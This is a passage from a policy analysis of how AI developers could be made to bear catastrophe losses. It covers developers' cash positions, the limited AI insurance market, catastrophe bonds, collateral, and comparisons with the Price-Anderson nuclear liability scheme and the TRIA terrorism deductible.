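| OpenAI | – | – | $50 billion annualised (October 2026) | $1.25 trillion sought (late 2026) | Probably, but outsiders cannot check |
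| xAI | – | – | $0.1 billion annualised (2024) | $80 billion (2025) | With its parent's help |
| Alphabet | – | Hundreds of billions | Hundreds of billions | Low trillions | Yes |
| Meta | – | Hundreds of billions | Hundreds of billions | Low trillions | Yes |
| Mistral | – | Mostly intangible | $0.03 billion annualised | $6 billion | No |

Anthropic's position has changed most. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30, more than six times the test amount, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. In November it sold shares to the public. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion of planned private placements with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980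 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and the founders received about $2 billion for the rest. Adding the company's proceeds to the June balance gives about $237 billion, before fees and assuming it spent roughly what it earned in between.

The company has already promised much of that money to its suppliers. According to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026), it has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within twelve months. If a disaster stopped its revenue and it still met the first year's commitments, about $167 billion would remain for victims, staff and everything else. That would cover a $100 billion judgment but not a $200 billion one. The remainder will shrink if spending on computing grows faster than income.

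Revenue shows even less about ability to pay, because a developer spends most of it on running and training models. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $693 million. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion. At that pace, Anthropic would need about two and a half years to generate $20 billion in cash. About $72 billion of its reported $80.7 billion net loss came from the rising value of notes that convert into shares, and of similar financing, and did not use any cash. Such notes count as debts until they convert, so book net assets are a poor guide to what Anthropic could have paid in June.

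The only real payment to compare is the $1.5 billion in Anthropic's 2025 accounts for settling Bartz, a copyright case brought by authors. This was a third of its revenue for the year, and since it also made an operating loss of $8.1 billion, its investors in effect paid. They kept investing, but the settlement did not threaten the business they were investing in.

OpenAI's figures support only a weaker conclusion. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* cites a source who said OpenAI had told investors that its annualised revenue (recent monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) had reached $50 billion. Neither that figure nor the valuation shows how much free cash the company has, so a statute that relied on OpenAI's retention would have to require the company to report that amount.

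xAI now belongs to Musk's SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June 2026. One of Trout's reasons for confidence in xAI has become weaker, though. He pointed out that its chips could be worth billions if it owned them, but Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers. Leased chips belong to the lessor, so selling them could not pay victims. Meta, meanwhile, is trying to raise up to $95 billion in its largest share sale ever, which suggests that even the richest developers have plans for most of their cash.

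Mistral's figures are old, but the company would have had to grow a great deal to pass. Selling the whole company at its 2025 valuation would have raised less than a third of the $20 billion.

Trout concluded that insolvency was not the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would run their companies much differently if they had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. The late-2026 figures strengthen his case for the leading developers at $20 billion, but much less so for a loss of several hundred billion dollars, the kind for which a legislator would want a backstop.

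### Why a valuation cannot pay victims

A company valued at $1.3 trillion might not easily be able to pay a $100 billion judgment. The $1.3 trillion is the price that investors put on its future profits, and it belongs to the shareholders. The company can turn it into cash only by selling new shares or borrowing, and after a disaster it would have to do so based on its value at that point.

Let V be the value of the business after the disaster, before it pays damages of D. Investors who supply D in cash will want at least D/V of the company. If V is still $1.3 trillion, the existing owners give up about 8 percent of the company to raise $100 billion. If the disaster cuts V by 80 percent, to $260 billion, they give up 38 percent. If V falls below $100 billion, nobody will supply the money on any terms, and the company cannot pay.

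Nobody knows how far V would fall in a disaster, but these valuations move a lot even without one. In early October 2026 prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth $2 trillion. By mid-November, after a briefing on its finances and a fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers. Khaleej Times reports that estimates fell by about $500 billion within a week, 25 times the amount in Trout's test. On the first day of trading the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and closed 17 percent above it.

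A disaster would damage a developer's finances more than a bad week in the markets would. Anthropic's five largest customers supply about a quarter of its revenue, so losing a few of them would hurt. AI shares would probably fall together, including those of the technology companies that invest in the developers and would be the obvious candidates to rescue them. A startup's other assets might also lose value. Trout notes that they are mostly algorithms, brand and employees' knowledge, and that many employees work in California, which does not enforce noncompete agreements.

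Victims would also have to share what is left. In an American bankruptcy they usually rank with the other unsecured creditors, behind lenders who hold collateral. If a bankrupt developer had $150 billion of assets and owed $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers for cancelled computing contracts, each would receive 37.5 cents on the dollar. The victims would get $37.5 billion, although the developer could have paid them in full if it had owed nothing else. These figures are hypothetical, but Anthropic's commitments show that suppliers' claims could be this large.

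### What insurers will sell

The leading developers could afford large insurance policies if anyone offered them. In *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, George Lewin-Smith, head of the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in describing strong demand, but the limits insurers offer in 2026 support his claim about supply. Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, AIUC offers up to $50 million, and Armilla raised its limit to $25 million in January. A developer that could combine all three for one event would have $125 million, or 0.6 percent of $20 billion.

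Insurers might sell somewhat more if a developer asked. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few specialists in unusual risks would cover up to a few hundred million dollars of AI catastrophe losses, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit. He doesn't expect the market to supply much more than $500 million. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports a similar figure from Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from a single company. Both are informal estimates from people in the trade, and an actual request for cover might turn out differently.

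At those prices, $500 million of cover would cost $30 million to $50 million a year, or 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Anthropic takes in $50 million in about six and a half hours. Cyber insurance usually costs only 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. Trout says that insurers typically aim to pay out 40 to 60 percent of their premiums in claims. On that basis, the AI price implies expected claims of 2.4 to 6 percent of the limit each year, equivalent to losing the whole limit once every 17 to 42 years. Part of the price probably reflects how little insurers know about the risk.

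Higher premiums alone would not lead insurers to offer much more coverage because, in Kalinich's view, they cannot price the many simultaneous claims that one faulty model could cause. An insurer that sells a developer a policy may also insure the hospitals, banks and shops that use the developer's model. None of the 26 insurance products, older policy types and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* covers losses that accumulate across policies in this way.

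Developers also cannot count on their ordinary policies. Trout considers it almost certain that these exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they also limit the payment for any single claim. Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard business policies, though AIG says it has no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they exclude AI claims. If the exclusions spread, more of the developers' customers will have uninsured losses and therefore a reason to sue the developer.

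Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover, with no exclusions for biological weapons or infrastructure failure, from an insurer with a high rating for financial strength. This is much more than the market offers, and he expects supply to fail at about $500 million. He wants the shortfall to push developers into forming the mutual he favours. At the market rate of 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, several times Mistral's annualised revenue in 2025. He suggests that if the mandate were extended to smaller firms, the required cover could depend on their level of activity.

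A mutual could in principle raise much larger sums, because its members are rich. Five developers that each put in $400 million would create a $2 billion fund. If each put in $4 billion, only 3 percent of the cash Anthropic held in June, the fund would match Trout's $20 billion ceiling. A mutual would also return any surplus to its members, and Trout thinks they might lend it engineers who understand the systems. But five members spread risk poorly. One large claim could empty the fund, and the remaining members would have to refill it just as their shares were falling. A flaw common to several models could bring several claims at once.

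Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the AI and insurance industries. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate company holds the investors' money in safe assets while the developer pays the investors a yearly return. The payout therefore does not depend on anyone's solvency after the disaster.

The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want a return of 10 to 14 percent, which is that 2 percent plus four to six times as much again. Five developers paying $10 million each could then support $350 million to $500 million of bonds. That total depends on how much developers are willing to pay, because the calculation puts no limit on what investors would supply. If each developer paid $100 million instead, the total would be $3.5 billion to $5 billion, close to the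 $3 billion to $5 billion that the article estimates the market could reach within years. But investors might not supply that much at 10 to 14 percent. Hurricane bonds appeal to them partly because hurricanes have little effect on share prices, whereas an AI disaster would hit both these bonds and the investors' technology shares.

The bonds' usefulness also depends on how they define a disaster. If they paid only after a court awarded damages, the payout would closely match the developer's liability, but victims could wait years for the money. If they paid after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to resources above a set level, the money would arrive sooner, but the bonds might not cover a disaster that took another form.

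| Source of private cover | Amount for one disaster | Yearly price, share of limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three policies on sale in 2026 | $125 million if combined | – | Insurers' stated limits |
| Specialist insurers, on request | Up to about $500 million | 6–10% | Trout's talks with insurers |
| First AI catastrophe bonds | $350–500 million, shared by five developers | 10–14% | AI Frontiers' assumptions |
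| Compulsory cover through a mutual | $2 billion or more | – | Trout's proposal |
| Larger bond market | $3–5 billion | – | AI Frontiers' forecast |
| Best-insured firms in other industries | Up to $20 billion | – | Trout's estimate |

In the near term, a developer might find about $1 billion of outside cover, or perhaps $5 billion to $7 billion if a mutual insurer were created and the bond market grew. If the state set its attachment point at $20 billion today, the developer would bear about $19 billion of any loss of $20 billion or more, whatever retention the statute named. Anthropic has enough cash to pay that, unlike Mistral.

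### Who ends up holding the layer

A captive insurer moves part of the developer's loss to another legal entity without bringing in outside money, so its layer counts as part of the retention. It can still change how safe the money is. If the captive holds government bonds that the developer's other creditors can't reach, victims are better protected than if the developer had only promised to pay, but a captive that holds loans to its parent will fail with the parent. Trout would bar developers from using captives to meet the mandate, mainly because captives would do nothing to correct overconfidence or the race for market share.

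Subsidiaries can make a retention smaller than it looks. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally have to pay a company's debts. If a statute imposed a $10 billion retention on a subsidiary with $100 million of assets, the real retention would be close to $100 million, however rich the parent was. Neither SpaceX nor Musk would automatically owe anything to victims of an xAI disaster. Trout counted Musk's fortune in xAI's favour, but Musk could decide after a disaster that the company was not worth saving.

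A parent guarantee would close this gap by binding the parent to pay what its subsidiary cannot. Alphabet would then cover Google DeepMind, and SpaceX would cover xAI. The law could also define the developer as the whole corporate group, so that moving a model into a new company would not change the retention. Without one of these rules, a developer could lower its retention by restructuring. A guarantee would still depend on the parent's finances, and a disaster at xAI would also hurt SpaceX's own AI business.

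### Would the state collect?

Even a developer with enough assets to pay might expect the government to excuse it from paying. Trout calls the resulting loss of caution charity hazard. It arises only if a disaster is large enough to force the government to act and the industry seems too important to fail. He thinks an AI disaster could be that large, and that the industry is coming closer to seeming too important to fail because administrations of both American parties have treated AI as critical to national security and the economy. Businesses also depend on AI. More than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times.

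The government could help without an open bailout, by paying for the emergency response, compensating victims itself or giving the developer cheap loans and contracts. Trout took a quick look at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little such charity, although the companies relied on the government's emergency services and money. The government may treat a developer whose model its own agencies use every day differently from an oil company. A disaster could also turn the public against the industry and make leniency politically difficult, as Trout acknowledges.

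A bankrupt developer could keep operating, because a court can reorganise a company so that its creditors become its owners. Shareholders would lose their whole investment, so they would still have reason to demand caution. But staff might leave during the proceedings. In 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to quit after its board removed Sam Altman, so a government might worry that a reorganised developer would lose the people who knew how to keep its models safe.

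A developer will act on what it expects the state to collect. Suppose the retention is $50 billion, and the developer sees a 20 percent chance that the state will demand all of it and an 80 percent chance that it will settle for $10 billion. Its expected payment is 0.2 × $50 billion + 0.8 × $10 billion, or $18 billion. A $20 billion retention would deter the developer more if the state was certain to collect it.

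Collateral can make collection nearly certain. The developer places cash or government bonds with an independent trustee before it trains or releases a model, and gets them back if it stops training and releasing models and no claims are outstanding. After a disaster, the trustee pays the victims. The state no longer has to decide whether to bankrupt a company it needs, because the company has already handed over the money. Other creditors cannot claim the collateral, so the victims in the bankruptcy example would receive all of it before the company's other assets were divided.

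The cost of posting collateral depends on what the developer would otherwise do with the money. If $10 billion of collateral earns 4 percent a year and the developer's investors expect 12 percent, posting it costs $800 million a year. That is about what $10 billion of insurance would cost at Trout's 6 to 10 percent, if it were available. The cost is smaller for a company that already keeps large reserves in short-term investments, because it mainly loses the freedom to spend them. Selling all of Mistral in 2025 would not have raised $10 billion, so a uniform collateral rule would shut out small developers even more than a uniform retention would.

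The developer keeps its incentive to be careful only if the money stays in its own account. Trout singles out the American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, funded mainly by a fixed tax per barrel, as an arrangement that gives firms no reason to be careful. A careless oil company pays the same tax as a careful one, and everyone shares the fund's losses. The trustee should also refuse shares in AI companies as collateral, because they would lose value in the same disaster the collateral was meant to cover.

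## Setting the layer at what insurers will sell: the Price-Anderson primary layer

American law already has one first-loss layer whose size depends on the supply of insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the owner of a nuclear reactor that can generate at least 100 megawatts of electricity, as all of today's commercial reactors can, must carry as much liability cover as private insurers will sell "at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms" (U.S. Code, *Indemnification and limitation of liability*). Congress did not set a dollar amount, so owners must buy more cover when insurers offer it, and nobody has to estimate how bad an accident could be.

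The amount is now $500 million per plant site, regardless of how many reactors it has. The rules in eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* (2026) let an owner rely on its own resources instead of insurance if three years of audited accounts show that it clearly has the money. But owners have always bought insurance, according to a draft report to Congress that Hanson (2021) approved in *SECY-21-0072* as chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

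### From $60 million to $500 million

In 1957 private insurers would provide at most $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act committed the federal government to pay the next $500 million and capped liability at the total, $560 million. Public money therefore attached at the limit of the private insurance market. In 1965 Congress decided that each further dollar of private cover would reduce the federal promise by a dollar. By 1974 insurers offered $110 million, and the federal share had fallen to $450 million.

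American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies that writes all the country's nuclear liability policies, in effect decides when the amount changes. In July 2023 it wrote to the NRC that it would raise its limit from $450 million to $500 million on January 1, 2024. The NRC then put the new figure in its rules without inviting public comment. The NRC's *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2023) explains that the act left the agency no discretion, so comments could not have changed the amount. The agency adopted the insurers' figure as it stood, even though the words "reasonable cost" might seem to let it turn down an expensive offer.

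ANI is the only seller, so it decides how much its customers must buy. Raising the limit brings in more premium but puts more of its members' capital at risk, and no competitor pushes them to do so. The members keep about two-thirds of the exposure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*. They pass the rest to reinsurers around the world and to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, so reactor owners themselves fund a small part of the private insurance.

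The draft that Hanson approved gives the required amounts up to 2017, in nominal and 2019 dollars. For 2024, the table converts $500 million using the 20.6 percent inflation increase that the NRC applied to another nuclear charge between its 2018 and 2023 adjustments.

| Year of change | Required cover ($ million) | In 2019 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 60 | 518 |
| 1966 | 74 | 584 |
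| 1975 | 125 | 594 |
| 1979 | 160 | 563 |
| 1989 | 200 | 412 |
| 2003 | 300 | 417 |
| 2010 | 375 | 440 |
| 2017 | 450 | 469 |
| 2024 | 500 | about 415 |

The layer has grown more than eightfold since 1960, but prices have risen more than tenfold, so it would have to be about $625 million today to match the $60 million of 1960. Insurers kept up with inflation until the late 1970s and then fell behind, because the amount did not change between 1979 and 1989, or between 1989 and 2003. Just before the 2003 increase, the $200 million limit was worth about $278 million in 2019 dollars, less than half the layer's value in 1975. The latest increase was also smaller than inflation, with the layer rising by 11 percent from 2017 to 2024 and prices by about a quarter.

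The NRC's draft was more favorable, saying that ANI's members had been raising the limit regularly, whatever the state of the wider insurance market, and that Congress need not intervene. The record since 2003 supports this view better than the record of the previous quarter-century. Still, unlike terrorism cover after 2001, nuclear cover has never disappeared, and the limit has never gone down.

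The limit also has little to do with the size of a nuclear accident. Over the first 61 years of the scheme, insurers paid about $522 million on all nuclear liability policies, slightly more than one site's limit today. In the draft, estimated offsite costs for the worst accidents modelled at American plants range from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, so the primary layer would cover between 1 and 8 percent of those costs. The Fukushima disaster in Japan cost more than $200 billion.

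### The pool that replaced the Treasury

Until 1975 the federal government covered damages directly above the insurers' layer. Congress then began to shift that responsibility to the reactor owners. If an accident at any large reactor caused damages above the primary layer, each owner would have to contribute up to $5 million for every large reactor it had. The law calls these contributions retrospective or deferred premiums because owners pay them only after a loss.

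The industry pool grew as utilities built more plants. When the NRC licensed the eightieth large reactor, in November 1982, the owners' contributions came to $400 million. Insurers then offered $160 million, so the two layers together reached the old cap of $560 million, which effectively ended the federal indemnity for large reactors. Since then, the industry pool rather than public money has covered losses above the insured layer.

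Each owner now owes up to $158 million per reactor for one accident. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which makes a pool of $15.0 billion on top of the $500 million of insurance. A 5 percent surcharge, payable if claims exceed both layers, brings the total to about $16.3 billion. The pool is now thirty times as large as the primary layer, up from two and a half times in 1982.

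Congress chose the size of the pool itself rather than tying it to what insurers would sell. In 1988 it raised the charge to $63 million per reactor as a compromise between paying victims and not overburdening utilities, and noted that this was less than a third of the premiums an average utility would pay over a reactor's 40-year life. It also required the NRC to adjust the charge for inflation. The NRC's *Inflation Adjustments to the Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations* (2023) confirms that the agency must still do so at least every five years. In constant dollars, the charge per reactor is more than five times what it was in 1975, while the insured layer is about 30 percent smaller. Almost all the growth in private money for nuclear victims has come from the charge Congress set.

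The rules limit what owners pay to $24.7 million per reactor in any one year, so the pool could supply only about $2.3 billion a year and would take seven years to pay out in full. An NRC analysis of utilities' accounts found that the owners it studied could afford $20 million to $50 million a year per reactor, and that above $50 million smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay. If victims need the money sooner, the NRC can ask Congress for it or, if Congress has approved, borrow from the Treasury, and the owners repay the advance with interest. The government has given up most of its share of the loss, but it can still advance money that the owners owe.

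It also makes those promises easier to collect. Every owner must show each year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow or accounts showing that enough cash would be available within three months. If an owner defaults, the NRC can pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and suspend its licence. The promises are still not fully backed by collateral held by a trustee, because an owner can rely on its accounts alone.

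Above $16.3 billion, the law doesn't guarantee any particular amount. Congress has committed to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary to compensate the public fully, which could include a special tax on reactor owners. The public attachment point for large reactors is therefore implicit. The scheme's formal layers would cover the cheapest of the modelled severe accidents but not the most expensive.

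### What the owner of a failed reactor would pay

In a $10 billion accident at one reactor, ANI would pay the first $500 million, and the owners of all 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the failed reactor would pay 1 percent of the damage, the same as the owner of a well-run reactor on the other side of the country. A company with twenty reactors would pay $2 billion, wherever the accident happened.

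The primary layer adds very little to this, because the owner has insured it and pays only the premium. In 2025 the premium averaged about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor and $1.5 million across all sites, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That is 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the limit, at most a twentieth of the 6 to 10 percent that Trout expects for AI catastrophe cover. ANI also puts about three-quarters of the premium into a reserve and returns part of it after ten years, depending on the whole industry's losses.

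Premiums could still encourage care if they followed it closely. ANI's engineers inspect sites and review areas such as fire protection, groundwater monitoring and emergency response. Seth Breitmaier, a director of risk engineering at ANI, said on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast by the insurance broker WTW, that poorly managed hazards can change a site's engineering rating factor and so its premium. He did not give a range for the change, so it is unclear how closely premiums follow inspection scores. Premiums also depend on factors unrelated to care, such as the number of people living nearby or an expensive data centre next door.

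If a bad inspection doubled the average premium, the owner would pay only $1.5 million more a year, which would not justify a $20 million repair if the owner's cost of capital were 8 percent. Even if premiums perfectly reflected how careful the owner was, the owner in the $10 billion accident would have had only another $500 million at stake beforehand, bringing its total exposure to 6 percent of the damage. ANI's power to refuse cover probably matters more, because an owner without insurance would have to prove its own resources to the NRC, which can revoke the licence of a plant without enough financial protection.

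A reactor owner's main potential loss is the plant itself. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers had $140 million of liability cover available and paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs. Cleaning up the site took about twelve years and cost roughly $973 million. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate property insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a site, but the owner still loses a reactor that would have earned money for decades. An AI developer faces no comparable loss, because a model that causes a disaster in someone else's hospital or power grid still works afterwards. A reactor owner's small liability stake is therefore a poor guide to how small a developer's retention could safely be.

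### Power multiplied by population

Price-Anderson sizes the layer for smaller power reactors by formula. It covers reactors that produce more than 10 megawatts of heat but generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. The required cover is

x = B × P

where B is $185 for each kilowatt of heat the reactor may produce, and P is a population factor between 1 and 2. To find P, the owner draws a circle around the reactor whose radius in miles is the square root of its heat output in megawatts. For each town or district wholly or partly inside the circle, the owner divides the population by the square of its distance from the reactor in miles, counting anything closer than one mile as one mile, and then adds up the results. A total of 1,000 or less gives a factor of 1. The factor is 1.2 up to 3,000, 1.4 up to 5,000, 1.6 up to 7,000, 1.8 up to 9,000 and 2 beyond that. The answer rounds up to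 the next $100,000 and cannot be below $4.5 million or above $74 million.

Imagine a reactor that produces 250 megawatts of heat and about 80 of electricity. Its base amount is $185 × 250,000, or $46.25 million, and its circle has a radius of nearly 16 miles. Three towns lie inside:

| Town | Population | Distance (miles) | Population ÷ distance² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 4 | 1,250 |
| B | 90,000 | 10 | 900 |
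| C | 45,000 | 15 | 200 |

The total is 2,350, so P is 1.2 and the owner must carry $55.5 million. If town B were five miles away instead of ten, it would contribute 3,600 and the total would be 5,050. P would then be 1.6, and the requirement would be $74 million, the maximum under the rule.

Unlike the rule for large reactors, this formula requires more coverage where an accident could do more harm. Heat output is a rough measure of how much radioactive material an accident could release, and the population factor measures how many people are close enough to be harmed. Neither term reflects how carefully the owner runs the plant. The formula also has no inflation adjustment. Its $74 million ceiling equals the private market's entire limit in 1966, when that sum was worth $584 million in 2019 dollars.

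The requirements jump at 100 megawatts of electricity. A reactor just below that size needs at most $74 million of cover and does not contribute to the pool, while one just above it needs $500 million and owes up to $158 million after an accident at another plant. The Congressional Research Service points to a NuScale design with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in a single pool of water. Such a plant could generate 462 megawatts with a single policy of no more than $74 million. Lawmakers who used a size threshold for AI would have to decide whether to count each model separately or add together everything a developer runs.

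### Where the government pays from the first dollar

Companies that run nuclear facilities for the Energy Department can operate without any layer beneath the public one. The law allows the department to require them to carry financial protection, but in practice they do not have to buy nuclear insurance. The department indemnifies them for their entire liability, up to a cap of $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. ANI does not insure government operations.

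The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that this indemnity is cost-effective and has no adequate alternative. The department has an interest in saying so, but where it reimburses a contractor's costs, it would also end up paying for the insurance. It relies on penalties instead. It can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and their staff can face criminal charges for knowing and wilful violations. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed the management fees it receives under the contract. Unlike a retention, a fine can apply even when no accident occurs, but inspectors have to find the violation.

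| Operator | Cover it must carry | Where federal money starts |
|---|---|---|
| Large reactor | $500 million per site, then the owners' pool | Only if Congress acts, above about $16.3 billion |
| Smaller power reactor | $4.5–74 million, by formula | At the formula amount |
| University or other nonprofit educational reactor | None | $250,000 |
| Energy Department contractor | Normally none | The first dollar |

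### How large the subsidy is

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability limit an unjustified subsidy because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters answer that the scheme gives victims a reliable source of money at little cost to taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service reports both positions but does not estimate the subsidy's dollar value. The guarantee may be valuable even though past payments have been low.

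For large reactors, a low primary layer mainly shifts costs from riskier reactors to safer ones, and is not in itself much of a subsidy from taxpayers. If ANI sold only $250 million of cover, the other owners would pay the next $250 million, and the public would lose only on accidents big enough to exhaust the pool. Taxpayers and victims carry the loss above $16.3 billion.

The value of that last part can be estimated roughly. The NRC's draft puts the probability of core damage at 5 percent over ten years, apparently for the whole American fleet, or about 0.5 percent a year. If every such accident cost $56.8 billion, the top of the modelled range, the uncovered part would be $40.5 billion and the expected cost about $200 million a year, or $2.1 million per reactor, which is more than the average site's premium. But most core damage accidents would cost far less, as Three Mile Island did.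 If only one in ten cost $56.8 billion, the expected cost would be about $0.2 million per reactor, and if one in ten cost $200 billion, as Fukushima did, it would be about $1 million. The estimate depends almost entirely on how often the very worst accidents happen, which nobody can measure well.

The subsidy to small reactors is easier to see because the government charges a fee for its layer. For the hypothetical 250-megawatt reactor, the NRC would indemnify up to $500 million above the owner's $55.5 million. The statutory fee is $30 a year per thousand kilowatts of heat, or $7,500. An average large reactor generates about thirteen times as much electricity, so its private premium, scaled down in proportion, would be around $85,000, more than eleven times the fee. The comparison is imperfect because private insurers also pay the small claims at the bottom and so have to charge more. Still,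 the fee seems too low to reflect the risk, and, as Trout pointed out, it gives the owner little reason to take more care.

### What the rule would give for AI

Applied literally to a frontier developer in 2026, the Price-Anderson rule would produce a layer of about $125 million, the sum of three policies on the market, or perhaps $500 million if specialist insurers joined in. If the state paid everything above that, it would owe at least $39.5 billion of the $40 billion loss in the earlier example. The $500 million would be less than half a percent of the cash Anthropic held in June. In the exponential model of safety spending, a developer spends nothing on safety unless it has more than $5 billion at stake, so neither layer would make it spend anything.

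The result is so low because the rule is based on insurers' ability to pay rather than developers'. That makes sense in an industry whose insurers can raise more money than its firms. But the richest frontier AI developers could pay hundreds of times the coverage insurers will sell them, so the size of the insurance market is a very poor guide to the retention they could bear.

The phrase "reasonable cost" would also matter more for AI than it does for reactors. Nuclear cover is cheap, so nobody has much reason to argue about its price. The $30 million to $50 million a year that $500 million of AI cover might cost would be a minor expense for Anthropic, but it could be more than a young startup's entire revenue. If a regulator compared the price with that of ordinary cyber insurance, it could decide that no AI cover was available at reasonable cost, and the required layer would be zero. An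 AI statute would need to specify whose budget or which market to use in judging what is reasonable.

The layer could also shrink when the risk became more obvious. ANI has never lowered its limit, but AI insurers are newer, and some general insurers are already seeking permission to exclude AI claims. After a serious incident, the maximum coverage available could fall to nothing, and an automatic rule would lower the developers' obligation with it. A minimum that developers had to provide from their own funds whenever insurers withdrew would prevent this. Price-Anderson's allowance for self-insurance shows how a regulator could verify that developers have the money, although it does not raise the amount required.

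The legal design around the nuclear layer may be more useful to AI lawmakers than the rule for its size. A reactor's policy covers anyone legally liable for an accident, including suppliers and contractors, so victims can claim against the reactor owner alone. Ordinary American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the dedicated layers still cover victims. With a similar arrangement for AI, insurers could exclude AI catastrophes from a hospital's general policy without leaving the hospital to bear the loss.

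With $500 million of insurance, five AI developers in a pool like the reactor owners' would each have to promise about $3.2 billion to match the $16.3 billion available for a reactor accident. That is nineteen times the maximum charge per reactor. A developer that caused a disaster would pay a fifth of the losses above the insured layer, compared with about 1 percent for the owner of a single reactor, so it would have much more reason to prevent disasters. An equal charge suits reactors because they are broadly alike, but AI developers are not: Anthropic could pay $3.2 billion from its cash, while the same charge could bankrupt a startup.

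## Setting the layer as a share of firm size: the terrorism insurance deductible

TRIA ties each insurer's deductible to the size of its business. An insurer must pay claims worth 20 percent of its previous year's premiums in the kinds of insurance the act covers before the Treasury pays it anything. An insurer with $10 billion of those premiums pays the first $2 billion of claims, and one with $100 million pays the first $20 million.

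The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, and the federal government reimburses them for part of what they pay out. The act applies to commercial property and casualty policies but not to life, health or homeowners' insurance. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

### From an attack to a federal payment

The Treasury secretary must first certify that an event was an act of terrorism, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The legal definition, which appears in the House Committee on Financial Services' report *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), covers violent or dangerous acts by people trying to coerce the American public or influence the government. The damage must occur in the United States, with a few exceptions such as American diplomatic missions, and the insured losses must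 exceed $5 million. Nobody can challenge the secretary's decision in court.

The second condition, the trigger, is that insured terrorism losses across the industry exceed $200 million in the year. Each affected insurer then pays its deductible and 20 percent of its losses above that, and the Treasury reimburses the other 80 percent. Once the industry's losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither insurers nor the government have to pay more, so policyholders bear the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026) notes that no attack has ever met the first condition, so the process is untested.

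Write P for an insurer's premiums and L for its losses. If the trigger is met and L is above the deductible, the insurer pays

0.2 × P + 0.2 × (L − 0.2 × P) = 0.16 × P + 0.2 × L

The table applies this to a large insurer and a small one.

| | Large insurer | Small insurer, trigger met | Small insurer, trigger not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premiums | $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Loss | $5 billion | $120 million | $120 million |
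| Deductible | $2 billion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Treasury pays | $2.4 billion | $80 million | 0 |
| Insurer pays | $2.6 billion | $40 million | $120 million |
| Insurer's payment as a share of premiums | 26% | 40% | 120% |

The 20 percent share also gives an insurer a reason to limit the damage above its deductible, which a flat retention would not.

How much of its loss the small insurer bears depends on its competitors' losses. If it is the only insurer with losses, the industry total is $120 million and the Treasury pays it nothing. If other insurers lose more than $80 million in the same year, the Treasury pays it $80 million.

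The trigger also sharply reduces what an insurer pays once losses pass $200 million. If the small insurer were the only one hit, it would pay all of a $199 million loss but only $56 million of a $201 million loss. An insurer just below the trigger would therefore gain about $143 million from another $2 million of claims, which gives it a strong incentive not to dispute doubtful ones.

Large insurers do not face this cliff. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums has a $200 million deductible, so any loss that uses up its deductible also meets the trigger. The trigger matters only to insurers whose premiums are below the trigger divided by the deductible percentage.

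### Where public money starts

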